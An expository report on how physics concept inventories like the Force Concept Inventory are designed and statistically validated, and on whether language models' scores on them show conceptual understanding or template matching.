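# Testing Whether Language Models Understand Concepts or Match Templates: Lessons from Physics Concept Inventories

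## How concept tests for physics students are built and checked

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of a few core concepts in a subject. It requires little or no calculation, and its wrong options reflect misconceptions, which are wrong ideas that lead a person to make similar errors across several questions. Teachers use these tests to find out what students learned from a course. Madsen, McKagan and Sayre (2014), in *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories*, counted more than 60 inventories for physics and astronomy. Lamkin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?*, list others for biology, engineering and computer science.

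Since 2023, researchers have also given these tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A student who picks the right answer may understand the physics or may only recognise the type of question. This doubt is stronger for a model, because its training text contains far more questions than any student sees. Test makers have worked on this problem with students for forty years. Some of their methods also work for models, while others depend on the test taker being a human student. Telling them apart requires knowing how the tests are made.

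### Students who could calculate

The work began at Arizona State University, where Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *The initial knowledge state of college physics students*, studied what students believe about motion before and after a first physics course. They gave nearly 1,500 students a test of simple qualitative questions. The right answers followed from Newton's laws, and the wrong ones expressed everyday beliefs, such as the idea that a moving body must have a force pushing it along. A semester of conventional lectures produced a gain of only about 14 percent, and the gain was the same for four professors with quite different styles, one of whom had twice won teaching awards. Students who earned A grades, almost entirely through exams made up of physics problems, averaged only about 75 percent on the test at the end. Mathematics was not the obstacle, since scores on a separate mathematics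 test correlated with the mechanics scores at just 0.19 once Halloun and Hestenes had removed a few reasoning questions.

Mazur (2007), in *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, recalls reading these results in 1990 and thinking that they could not apply to Harvard students. Then one of his students, taking the same test, asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught or in the way that came naturally. Mazur began putting pairs of problems on the same topic on exams. The first problem on a spring 1991 midterm showed a circuit of identical bulbs with a switch, and students had to say which quantities would increase, decrease or stay the same when the switch closed. The last problem gave numbers for another circuit, and students had to set up and solve two equations. The class averaged 4.9 points out of 10 on the first problem and 6.9 on the last, which most physicists would call harder.

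Individual students' scores are more informative than the averages. Of the students, 52 percent did roughly equally well on both problems, 39 percent did substantially worse on the qualitative one, and only 9 percent did worse on the numerical one. Over 40 percent believed that closing the switch doesn't change the current from the battery, yet many of them solved the equations correctly. A single pair of problems is weak evidence because the two can differ in many other ways, but Mazur saw the same trend in many other pairs that semester. His explanation is that students had learned recipes. They recognize a familiar type of problem and follow a procedure that gives the right number whether or not they know why.

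The best-known test for catching this is the Force Concept Inventory, or FCI. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, designed it as an improvement on the 1985 test and took about half of its questions from there. The original had 29 questions. The 30-question version that people now usually mean dates from a 1995 revision, according to PhysPort, a website that distributes such tests to teachers. Each question asks the student to choose between Newton's account of a situation and common-sense alternatives. Hestenes and colleagues divided the concept of force into six parts: the description of motion, each of Newton's three laws, the way several forces on one body add up, and the different kinds of force. They also listed 28 misconceptions and the wrong options that point to each, and referred readers to a longer catalogue by Halloun and Hestenes (1985), in *Common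 sense concepts about motion*.

Most professors find the FCI's questions trivial until they see how their own students answer them. Hestenes and colleagues put little weight on any one question, since a student without Newton's concepts sometimes chooses the right answer and a student who has them sometimes slips. They relied on the pattern of answers because they believed that only someone who thinks in Newton's terms would choose the Newtonian answer nearly every time. Researchers have argued ever since over what the total score measures in students, but this has not hurt the test's standing. PhysPort cites an analysis of 31,000 college students in which classes with interactive teaching achieved 39 percent of their possible improvement on the FCI, and lecture classes achieved 22 percent. Results like these persuaded many physicists to change how they teach.

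### From interviews to options

In *Development and Validation of Instruments to Measure Learning of Expert-Like Thinking*, Adams and Wieman (2010) describe six steps for building a concept test and estimate that the work takes a good PhD-level researcher roughly half a year. The invented example below illustrates the steps.

Test makers first decide which concepts to cover. Adams and Wieman recommend talking to six to ten experienced teachers or other experts and leaving out any idea that does not come up consistently, because such a test is useful only if nearly all experts share the ideas in it. Lamkin and colleagues instead worked from the stated aims of 38 university courses. The list has to be short, since a half-hour test has room for only 20 to 30 questions. Suppose the list includes Newton's third law: when two bodies interact, they exert forces on each other that are equal in size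 and opposite in direction.

Next comes an open question, without options:

> A heavy trolley rolls along a level track and hits a light trolley that is standing still. While the two are touching, how does the force of the heavy trolley on the light one compare with the force of the light trolley on the heavy one?

A few students answer the open question in think-aloud interviews, speaking every thought as they work while the interviewer stays almost silent. At this early stage, the interviewer may interrupt to ask what a word means to the student. Adams and Wieman discovered this way that many students outside the sciences pictured something like a field of grass when discussing electric fields. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) cites the same problem, that students can use an expert's terms and mean something else by them, as a reason for collecting feedback from students and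 laypeople. If twenty interviews reveal no common patterns of thought, Adams and Wieman advise dropping the topic. If patterns do appear, a whole class answers the open question in writing, and the researchers sort the answers by the idea behind them.

The frequent wrong answers then become distractors, the wrong options of a multiple-choice item (an item is one question together with its options). Halloun and Hestenes built their test this way from written answers, over three years and with more than 1,000 students. For the trolleys the result might look like this:

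| Option | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| A. The heavy trolley exerts the larger force. | The bigger or more active body wins the struggle. |
| B. Only the heavy trolley exerts a force. | A body at rest is an obstacle, and obstacles do not push. |
| C. The two forces are equal throughout. | Newton's third law; the right answer. |
| D. The heavy trolley's force is larger at first, then the two are equal. | Equal forces would cancel, so nothing could start to move. |
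| E. The light trolley exerts the larger force. | A heavy body needs a larger force to slow it down. |

Option A is tempting because the collision affects the trolleys unequally. If their masses are 3 kg and 1 kg and each feels a force of size F, their accelerations are F/3 and F/1, so the lighter trolley's velocity changes three times as fast. Many students see the unequal effect and infer an unequal force. Hestenes and colleagues describe the ideas behind A and B at length. They also met three physics graduate students who confused a pair of forces on two bodies with a balance of forces on one, which is the mistake behind D. Option E is based on a guess about what students think, which would need to be checked in interviews.

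Option A also has a weakness, because the heavy trolley is the one moving. A student may choose A because of the mass or because of the motion, and the answer does not show which. A second item, with the light trolley rolling into the heavy one, would separate the two ideas. Adding reasons to the options ("the heavy trolley, because it is moving") would be a mistake. Adams and Wieman found in interviews that students struggle with such options, since they may accept one half and reject the other. They also recommend using students' own wording and avoiding clues to the right answer, such as an option's length or words like "always" and "never". Good distractors draw students to wrong answers, and Madsen and colleagues point out that students score well below chance on some inventories.

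Experts next have to agree on the item's correct answer and on whether the idea is worth testing. In 1985, eleven graduate students checked the answers and agreed on every question. Adams and Wieman would no longer count graduate students as experts, because they see physicists' thinking about many basic topics change between graduate school and a faculty post. Expert approval alone is not enough. Adams and Wieman describe a genetics question that every expert thought was clear, but that students in interviews answered correctly without reasoning about genetics.

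Developers then hold a second round of interviews, typically with 20 to 40 students, to find out whether students read the items as intended and whether those who choose the right option do so for the right reason. This time the interviewer has to wait until the student has finished the whole test before asking for explanations, because people usually perform better when they have to explain their thinking as they go. Hestenes and colleagues dropped two questions from the FCI at this stage, after graduate students misread them more often than not. They held their interviews only after writing the test, an order that Adams and Wieman criticise.

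*Developing an Action Concept Inventory* (2016) describes the full sequence on a small scale: 31 think-aloud interviews on open questions, 18 multiple-choice questions with distractors drawn from those interviews, a trial with a first-year class, 20 further interviews, and a review by four experts from several countries. The thermodynamics test in *Development and Validation of a conceptual survey instrument* (2021) began with 15 interviews, and nine more, held when the test was almost complete, led to changes in wording. Adams and Wieman add that interviews provide evidence only about the population the interviewed students come from. This restriction matters a great deal for language models. If twenty students choose option C by reasoning from Newton's third law, that is evidence that C indicates such reasoning in similar students, but not in a model, which may reach C in another way.

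Concept tests take a lot of work to build and are easy to spoil. Hestenes and colleagues printed the FCI in full for teachers to use, but they warned that students can memorise its answers and that what matters is the reasoning behind them. PhysPort now gives the tests only to verified educators and keeps the answer key behind a login, and most developers ask teachers to collect every copy after use. Opinions differ on how necessary these precautions are. Adams and Wieman saw no sign that open publication had damaged the FCI, since scores had stayed stable for decades where teaching had not changed. They plausibly attributed this to the test not counting towards a grade, which leaves students with no motive to look for the answers. But a program that gathers text for training can collect the answers whether or not anyone wants them. The question about the trolleys is invented, so printing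 it does not expose a real test item.

### The statistics of a trial

In the final step, a few hundred students or more take the test, and the researchers compute statistics. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 students answer the trolley item, and 62 choose C, 25 choose A, 6 choose D, 5 choose B and 2 choose E. The test writers expected E to attract students, but it evidently doesn't, so it needs replacing.

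*Item difficulty* is the share of students who answer correctly, so a high value means an easy item:

p = right answers / students = 62 / 100 = 0.62

The University of Washington's guidance on item analysis gives 0.70 as the ideal proportion of students answering a five-option question correctly if the aim is to tell strong students from weak ones. This is slightly above the midpoint between guessing (0.20) and a perfect result (1.00). Adams and Wieman prefer a wide range of difficulties, so that the test is informative for both beginners and advanced classes.

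*Discrimination* compares the students with the highest total scores and those with the lowest. If 24 of the top 27 students answer the trolley item correctly and 9 of the bottom 27 do, then

D = p(top) − p(bottom) = 24/27 − 9/27 = 0.56

An item with discrimination near zero is usually a poor one, but this rule from ordinary exams can mislead when a concept test is given before and after a course. An item that nearly all students fail before a good course and pass afterwards has discrimination close to zero both times, yet it is one of the most useful items on the test because it shows that the teaching worked.

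*Reliability* concerns the test as a whole. The Kuder–Richardson formula 20, or KR-20, measures how far the items rise and fall together. With k items, and with s² for the variance of the total scores, it reads

KR-20 = [k / (k − 1)] × [1 − (sum of p(1 − p) over all items) / s²]

For example, a test might have 30 items, each answered correctly by 60% of students (p = 0.6), and total scores with a standard deviation of 6 points. The sum of p(1 − p) across the items is then 30 × 0.24 = 7.2, the variance of total scores is 36, and KR-20 = (30/29) × (1 − 7.2/36) = 0.83. If answers to different items were unrelated, the variance would be only 7.2 and KR-20 would be zero. Halloun and Hestenes reported values of 0.86 before instruction and 0.89 after it, which they called unusually high.

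A high KR-20 doesn't always indicate a better test, because redundant questions also raise it. If every item on the imaginary test were printed twice and each student gave the same answer both times, the sum of the item variances would double to 14.4, the variance of the total scores would quadruple to 144, and KR-20 would rise to 0.92, although the test would measure nothing new. Adams and Wieman therefore think a high KR-20 on a concept inventory may be a sign of redundant questions. They prefer to give the test at the start of the same large course in two successive years and correlate the results. For their own tests, the correlation has consistently been above 0.90.

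All these figures mix the item with the class. The same question looks easy at Harvard and hard in a high school. *Item response theory* (IRT) is an attempt to pull the two apart: each student has an ability, θ, on a scale where 0 is usually the average, and each item has a curve that gives the chance of a right answer at every ability. In the two-parameter version the curve is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

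Here b is the ability at which the chance is one half, and a sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. If the trolley item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a student with θ = 0.5 has a chance of 0.50, a student one unit higher has 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) = 0.82, and a student one unit lower has 0.18. With a = 0.5, the last two chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, so the item would distinguish between the students much less well. Researchers estimate all the abilities and item parameters together from the full table of students' answers.

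The two-parameter curve falls towards zero for very weak students, even though guessing among five options gives a one-in-five chance of being right; a three-parameter version adds a floor. The model also assumes that a single ability underlies all the answers, which is doubtful for a test that deliberately covers several concepts. Adams and Wieman also note that IRT needs specialised software and samples of 200 to 1,000 students, and they are content with a simpler graph of the share of students at each total score who got the item right. *Approaches to data analysis of multiple-choice questions* (Ding and Beichner, 2009) explains both the older statistics and IRT for physics teachers. Interest in IRT has grown since, partly because it allows a computer to choose each next question to suit the student. Researchers can also check whether an item's curve is the same in different groups. *The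 Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (Naylor, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) used a related model and found large differences between American and South African students on 14 of the 30 FCI items, even among students who had mastered the same skills.

### Two ways to arrive at the right answer

Every statistic above could look excellent in a class whose better students had only memorised "collision, so equal forces". With students, the interviews are meant to catch this. In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) describes the inventory as an attempt to separate real mastery from memorisation, pattern matching and mechanical calculation. West asks whether ChatGPT's behaviour gives the appearance of understanding, and leaves aside whether it truly understands physics because physicists are not equipped to know. Behaviour is the right thing to examine, but the appearance of understanding has to hold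 across more than one question.

In this report, an item's surface means its wording, objects, numbers, layout and pictures, as opposed to the principle that decides the answer. *Conceptual understanding* here means a tendency to answer by that principle even when the surface changes, and to change the answer when the principle requires it. *Template matching* means answering from an item's resemblance to familiar items, whether or not the same principle applies.

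A student who reasons from Newton's third law and one who has memorized a template will both choose option C on the trolley item, but changing the item can distinguish them. If the trolleys are replaced with a ferry that bumps into a drifting rowing boat, the forces are still equal, but a student who knows only the trolley question may not notice that it is the same case. If the scene stays the same but the question asks which trolley undergoes the larger change of speed, the answer is the lighter one, and a student who has learned to reply "equal" to questions about colliding trolleys will get it wrong. The same student may also reason from the third law about collisions but rely on a template for a book lying on a table.

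A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, a program goes through an enormous collection of text and adjusts the numbers to make each actual next token more probable. Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) explain in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* that developers later train the model further for particular tasks, which is called fine-tuning. For a chatbot, this includes training on human feedback about its answers. To produce an answer, the software usually draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, and West had ChatGPT regenerate its responses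 to see how stable they were. A model's result on the trolley item is better reported as a share, such as option C in 17 of 20 runs, than as the single letter a student gives when sitting the test once.

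## When right answers justify a claim of understanding

A teacher can't test a student on every case in which two bodies push on each other, so the teacher infers from right answers to the trolley item and a few others that the student would also be right about ferries, footballs and planets. This inference about students is so familiar that people seldom state its premises. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) stated them in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* because they doubted that the premises hold for language models.

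### From a few answers to all of them

Their framework starts from X, the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each text x in X the value 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f∗, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a human might hold, so it consists of f∗ and the misunderstandings that occur among people. A *keystone set* S is then a minimal set of texts for which the following is true:

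if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S, then f = f∗

In other words, among people, only someone who understands the concept gets every question in S right. "Minimal" means that dropping any question would let some misunderstanding through. The teacher's inference now has three premises:

1. The student answers every question in S correctly.
2. The student's interpretation is one that a human might hold.
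3. Every human misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer somewhere in S.

The student's interpretation is therefore f∗, so the student will also be right about the rest of X. Marking the test establishes whether the answers are correct. Test writers collect misconceptions and turn them into distractors to make sure that each misconception leads to an error. Nobody checks whether a student's interpretation is a human one, because it must be, but a model's interpretation may not be.

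The trolley item is an example. Each text is the claim that, in some situation, two bodies exert forces of equal size on each other. By Newton's third law, this claim is always true. The table compares the law with three human misconceptions and with one invented rule that no researcher has reported in students.

| Rule | Heavy trolley hits a light one at rest | Trolley hits an identical one at rest | Heavy trolley pushes a light one at constant speed | Ferry bumps into a drifting rowing boat |
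|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's third law | equal | equal | equal | equal |
| The heavier body exerts the larger force | unequal | equal | unequal | unequal |
| The body that causes the motion exerts the larger force | unequal | unequal | unequal | unequal |
| The forces are equal only while nothing speeds up or slows down | unequal | unequal | equal | unequal |
| The forces are equal if both bodies have the same name | equal | equal | equal | unequal |

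If the three misconceptions were the only ones people had, the collision between the heavy and the light trolley would be a keystone set by itself, because all three lead to a wrong answer there. The identical trolleys and the push at constant speed would together form another. Both questions are needed because a student who reasons from mass gets the identical trolleys right, and a student who reasons from balance gets the push at constant speed right.

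The rule about names gives the right answer to every trolley question and fails only with the ferry and the rowing boat. It would be a strange rule for a person to believe, but a network trained on text could conceivably learn something like it, because textbook collisions often involve two trolleys or two carts and often end with equal forces. When a model agrees with f∗ on a keystone set but not everywhere, Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They write F_l for the set of interpretations that language models might hold, and conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if F_l = F_h. In their experiments, models often failed to apply concepts they had just defined correctly.

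### Are human misunderstandings few and orderly?

Right answers show that a person understands a concept only if F_h is small. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, and who will therefore get every haiku wrong in the same way. They say exams work because F_h is small, but they don't test this. Physics is a good place to test it, because researchers have studied misconceptions in few subjects as closely as in mechanics.

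In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller applied factor analysis to students' answers on the Force Concept Inventory. This method identifies groups of questions that the same students tend to get right or wrong together. If students had a concept of force with the six parts that the test's designers described, the questions on each part should have formed a group. They did not, and Huffman and Heller warned teachers against concluding that the inventory measures students' understanding of a force concept.

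Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that the six parts describe Newton's theory and were never meant to describe students' minds. Student beliefs, they wrote, are "bundles of loosely related and sometimes inconsistent concepts", so a class that does not yet think in Newton's terms should show no such groups. They set 85 percent as the score above which they were confident that a student is a Newtonian thinker.

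Huffman and Heller then looked at 103 university students above that threshold. They could calculate 300 correlations between pairs of questions, and only 22 were higher than 0.19. High scores, they concluded, do not show a coherent concept either. In a second reply, *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes objected to the statistic itself. For two questions it is

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

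where a is the number of students who get both questions wrong, d the number who get both right, and b and c the numbers who get only one right. Take 500 students who understand the topic. If one of them has a bad day and misses both questions while the rest get both right, r = 1. If instead two students miss one question each, r = −1/499, or about −0.002. If nobody makes a mistake, the formula gives 0/0. A correlation therefore reveals almost nothing about people who nearly always answer correctly.

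The objection is sound, but it also undermines the first reply, in which Hestenes and Halloun guaranteed that physics professors' answers would correlate almost perfectly on every pair of questions. The correlation formula would mostly give 0/0 for professors. The remaining support for the 85 percent threshold comes from Hestenes and Halloun's experience interviewing high scorers and comparing their results on other tests. This is respectable evidence, but only about students.

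By then both sides agreed that students' wrong ideas do not form a neat system. Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, had gone further with his theory of *knowledge in pieces*, in which people's intuitive physics consists of hundreds or thousands of small ideas, such as "more effort gives more result", and the situation determines which come to mind. The opposing view is that children hold a few coherent theories. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) had classified almost 90 percent of 105 children and teenagers as consistently using one of seven meanings of "force". When diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, asked 30 children similar questions, only five children's answers fully fitted any of those meanings. The answers looked more like the product of 15 to 20 different models than of seven. Of the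 21 children older than preschool age, 4 changed their answer when the interviewer later repeated the same question.

One of their tasks was about the third law. The children saw a big block leaning on a small one, and then a small block leaning on a big one. The two blocks push on each other equally in both cases, but 13 of 19 children viewed the forces differently depending on which block was leaning. Eight children who fell into the same category on the earlier questions gave seven different patterns of answers.

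These children had not studied physics, and the sample was small, so the results do not carry over directly to university students taking an inventory. Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring sources of variation in studies of knowledge structure coherence*, report that the consistency of students' explanations of force has varied substantially between countries, and in Turkey by grade and academic major. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, gave students four of the inventory's questions in open-ended form. The share of right answers was about the same as with options, but a significant percentage of the answers fitted none of the options.

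So human misunderstandings are more numerous and less orderly than the haiku example suggests. Still, inferring understanding from right answers only requires that misunderstandings cause at least one error on the test, and a jumble of half-formed ideas is unlikely to produce thirty Newtonian answers in a row.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

A *false positive* is a right answer from someone who does not understand what the question tests. The best-studied case is an FCI question in which a car pushes a truck at constant speed. By Newton's third law, the truck pushes back on the car just as hard. Many students give that answer because they misapply Newton's first law and think constant speed means the forces must balance. The same mistake leads to option D of the trolley item, and it is the rule in the fourth row of the table above. In *A methodology for generating subquestions for the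 Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024), a student interviewed about a neighbouring question said the forces were equal because the vehicles were connected and moving at the same speed.

In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) measured how common this is. They chose four FCI questions and added ten subquestions, each about a single idea that one of the four depends on. For the question about the car and the truck, one subquestion asked about the reaction to the car's push and another about the force that balances that push. They counted a correct answer to a main question as a false positive if the student got any of its subquestions wrong. They analysed the answers of 1,110 students, mostly first-years, at four Japanese universities.

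Among students who scored 15 out of 30 on the inventory, 55 percent gave a false positive on the car and truck question. The figures were 57 and 62 percent on two questions about the path of a moving ball, for which interviews had also found wrong reasoning, and 11 percent on a fourth question, for which they had not. False positives on these four questions therefore contributed an average of 1.85 points, about an eighth of these students' scores. For students with a perfect score, the proportion was about 2 percent, which fits the view that high totals are more trustworthy than single answers.

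The method counts a student who understands the concept but makes a careless slip on a subquestion as a false positive, and it fails to detect one who gets the subquestions right by faulty reasoning. Estimates for the whole inventory are much less reliable. Hull, Yasuda and colleagues, in *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, conclude that a student's true score can be less than half of the raw score, but they had to use the one ordinary question to represent 26 others.

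Memorised answers are another source of false positives. Halloun and Hestenes found that students who memorise the correct options score higher, but the gain soon fades, probably because the wrong options appeal to them more than what they learned by rote. In people, then, misconceptions help to limit these false positives. A language model's parameters stay the same between tests unless someone trains it further, so there is no reason to expect a memorised answer to fade.

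### How much the framework demands

Mancoridis and colleagues state their condition in two ways. The formal result says that keystone sets are valid for models *if* F_l = F_h. The abstract and the conclusion say that human tests are valid *only if* models misunderstand concepts in the ways that humans do, and this stronger claim does not follow. What a test needs is that

for every f in F_l other than f∗, there is at least one x in S with f(x) ≠ f∗(x)

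A model could follow the rule that the body mentioned first always exerts the larger force. As far as anyone knows, no student believes this, but the rule is harmless because it gives a wrong answer to the first trolley question. Non-human misunderstandings are a problem only if they lead to right answers on every question in S. Test makers can therefore repair a human test by adding questions on which more of these misunderstandings lead to wrong answers. The ferry question would be enough to detect the rule about names.

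Such repairs have a limit, because Mancoridis and colleagues define F_l to cover any possible language model. Someone could train a network to follow almost any rule, including one that is right on every question of a published test and wrong elsewhere, so no short test is valid for that F_l. In practice, people want to know about the models that companies build, and for those the question is one of probability. Let u be the chance that a test taker who understands the concept passes the test, and w the chance that one who doesn't understand it passes. Passing multiplies the odds of understanding by u/w. If the odds were even beforehand and u = 0.9, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 0.90 when w = 0.1, as it might be for students on a good test, but only to 0.60 when w = 0.6 because many unsuspected rules pass the test.

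Adding questions helps only if their false positives have different causes. If each of five questions has a false-positive rate of 0.55 and the errors are independent, the chance of passing all five without understanding is 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. If one template fits all five, the chance remains 0.55. Interviews and subquestions give some idea of w for students, but student data cannot supply it for models.

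The idea of a single correct interpretation also needs some tolerance. Hestenes and Halloun admitted that one FCI question does not have exactly one Newtonian answer. Even Newton's third law has exceptions, since the magnetic forces between two moving charges need not be equal and opposite, and physicists have to include the field's momentum to show that total momentum is conserved. The demand that f equal f∗ on every text in X is the most awkward, because a professor who slips on one hard problem would not count as understanding force. Hestenes and Halloun allowed for slips, which they thought affected fewer than 10 percent of a Newtonian thinker's answers.

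A function must also give the same text the same value each time, and neither people nor models reliably do so. In *A Friendly Introduction to "Knowledge in Pieces"*, diSessa (2018) describes a student, J, who was asked to explain what happens to a ball thrown into the air. She answered correctly that only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand. When the interviewer asked what happens at the top, J began to change her account, and within minutes she was describing an upward force from the hand that gravity balances at the peak and then overcomes. Several sessions later, after instruction, she again gave the right explanation and then slipped back into the wrong one. She felt that the two explanations were really the same. Another student, K, began with the wrong account, corrected it without help and never returned to it. A test that recorded only first answers would have ranked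 J above K. One could keep the framework by treating everything said earlier in the conversation as part of the text x, but the number of possible misunderstandings would then grow enormously, and a small keystone set would be hard to find.

In their experiments, Mancoridis and colleagues treat a correct definition as a keystone for people, meaning that it is enough to show understanding. Yet they concede that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it, and that we can't tell until we see the student apply it. J could explain the toss and still go wrong. In *A new approach for uncovering student resources with multiple-choice questions* (2019), researchers asked students to think of an explanation for every option, whether they believed it or not. On one question about a ship firing at two targets, 11 students correctly explained the right answer but thought a wrong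 answer was at least as likely. So people, too, can state an idea correctly and fail to use it. To show that models differ from people in this way, researchers have to give both the same tasks and compare how often each fails.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the concept

Hestenes and Halloun considered a wrong answer on the FCI much more informative than a right one, because the questions are so easy for a Newtonian thinker that only carelessness could explain a miss. This reasoning holds as long as wrong answers rarely have other causes, but a language model may miss questions for many other reasons.

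Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker produces on a given occasion, perhaps while tired or distracted. The same distinction applies to physics tests. Hull, Yasuda and Mae point out that students who understand projectiles can still miss an FCI question about a ball dropped from an aeroplane if they overlook the words about an observer on the ground and picture the fall as a passenger would see it. One student in the interviews missed a question about a rocket because two of the drawn paths looked too similar. A model may also misread a drawing, or answer in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise.

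Lin's (2027) review of psychological research on language models, *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites experiments in which trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Lin's broader argument concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability. Because validity applies to an interpretation of scores rather than to the test itself, a test validated with people must be validated again for models. Accordingly, in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science Topics*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) claim only that their scores reflect observed performance, not underlying competence, despite the word "understanding" in the title.

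That caution is sensible, but if researchers can attribute every failure to performance, no result could show that a model lacks a concept. They need a control question to tell a performance problem from a missing concept. Suppose a model sees the trolley collision as a drawing and answers correctly in 8 of 20 runs. A control question about the same drawing might ask which trolley was moving before the collision. If the model gets that right only 9 times, it probably can't read the drawing, and the researchers should describe the scene in words and try again. If it gets the control right 20 times, misreading the drawing doesn't explain its errors, and the 8 out of 20 is evidence against its grasp of the third law. Any help must leave out the concept being tested, so the prompt shouldn't remind the model of Newton's third law.

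Marking a model down for reaching the right answer by an unusual method would be just as mistaken. Students usually answer the trolley question from the third law, but conservation of momentum also works. If the 3 kg trolley loses 0.5 metres per second, the 1 kg trolley must gain 1.5, because 3 × 0.5 = 1 × 1.5. Each trolley's momentum changes by the same amount during the same contact, so the average forces are equal. A model that answered this way, and was still right when the trolleys were replaced with boats, would have used a principle that determines the answer, even if no student in the interviews had thought of it.

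## What models score on physics concept inventories

Researchers gave chatbots the Force Concept Inventory within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 answered 15 of the 30 questions correctly on its first attempt. GPT-4, then a few weeks old, answered 28 correctly, outscoring about 96 percent of students at the end of a physics course at a large public university.

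Both chatbots accepted only text at the time, so West had to describe in words the figures that 20 of the questions refer to. One question shows a ball swung in a circle on a string and asks which of several drawn paths it follows when the string breaks. Describing one path as "tangential to the circle" would have invited simple word association, so West wrote that the ball is moving north and gave the paths as compass directions. GPT-3.5 gave the right principle, that the ball continues along the tangent, but answered that a ball moving north would head east. GPT-4 got the direction right. West thought the rewording might have changed what seven of the questions test. For example, if the text gives the positions of moving objects as numbers, a reader can calculate instead of interpreting a picture.

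GPT-4's answers hardly changed when West asked for new ones or altered irrelevant details, such as replacing a boy who throws a steel ball with a girl who tosses a rock. It did much worse on a question in everyday language, although it had correctly answered the FCI question that inspired it. West described racing a toy truck and a small toy car off a dining table with a toddler, and asked whether the truck flew further because it was bulkier. GPT-4 agreed that it might have, since its greater mass would give it more momentum. But how far a toy flies after leaving the table depends on its speed, not its mass. If the same force F pushes both toys over the same distance d, each leaves with speed v = √(2Fd/m), so a truck four times as heavy leaves at half the speed and lands half as far away. The parent had probably pushed the truck harder. West admits that the new version is more difficult,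 and tried only three such questions.

Later chatbots accept pictures, and researchers now usually upload a screenshot of each question. *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025) used this method with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 69 percent on the English FCI. *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics* (Reid and Galloway) repeated the test before trying rewritten questions. GPT-4o again scored 69 percent, and GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 86 percent. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) used screenshots of 20 FCI questions, and GPT-5.1 was right in 76 percent of trials.

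All of these scores are below the 93 percent that GPT-4 reached in 2023. The pictures are a more likely reason than the newer models being worse at mechanics. GPT-4o received the question about the ball on a string as a picture, three times in each of 32 languages. In 96 attempts it chose the right path once and the same wrong path 88 times, often after a physically reasonable explanation. GPT-4 had answered West's wording of this question correctly every time.

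Deutsch and Oca asked each question 100 times. The model answered 11 questions correctly every time, three 98 times each, and three never. It answered the remaining three correctly 131 times in 300 trials. The average of 76 percent therefore describes hardly any individual question. It is also less certain than one would expect from 2,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, but repeating a question reveals little more about a model's grasp of mechanics. If the 20 questions are treated as a sample of all possible questions on the subject, the margin is about 17 points. On 26 questions from an inventory on electricity and magnetism, GPT-5.1 scored 57 percent, again answering 11 questions correctly every time and a few almost never.

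### Fifty-four inventories

Kortemeyer and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 54 inventories from PhysPort, including the FCI. They submitted each screenshot of the inventories three times in every available language, 35 languages in all, and collected 14,022 answers. On the English versions, GPT-4o averaged 71 percent, with scores from 27 percent on a test of geometrical optics to 97 percent on one of thermodynamics. By subject, it scored lowest on laboratory skills, at 35 percent. In 69 percent of the comparisons, GPT-4o beat the published average of students who had taken a course. That average is a modest standard because developers aim for items of medium difficulty, which puts average student scores near 50 percent.

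GPT-4o's scores on the FCI ranged from 20 percent in Punjabi, the score expected from guessing, to 74 percent in Portuguese. The test covers the same physics in both languages, so gaps in physics knowledge can't explain most of the difference. GPT-4o may have had trouble recognising some scripts, and some translations may be poor, since Kortemeyer and colleagues could not check most of them. But the same items tended to be hard in every language. GPT-4o's answers in other languages were right 82 percent of the time on items it got right all three times in English, and only 18 percent of the time on items it missed all three times.

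Wrong answers also tended to repeat. If a model chose at random among four wrong options, three wrong answers would match in 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 percent, of cases. GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer all three times on 53 percent of the items it missed three times. Something about these items leads the model to a particular mistake, but the answer letters alone don't show what it is.

Pictures are part of the explanation, but they seem to do little harm unless the model has to read them. GPT-4o correctly answered 81 percent of items without a picture, 79 percent of items whose picture only repeats the text, and 49 percent of items that require the picture.

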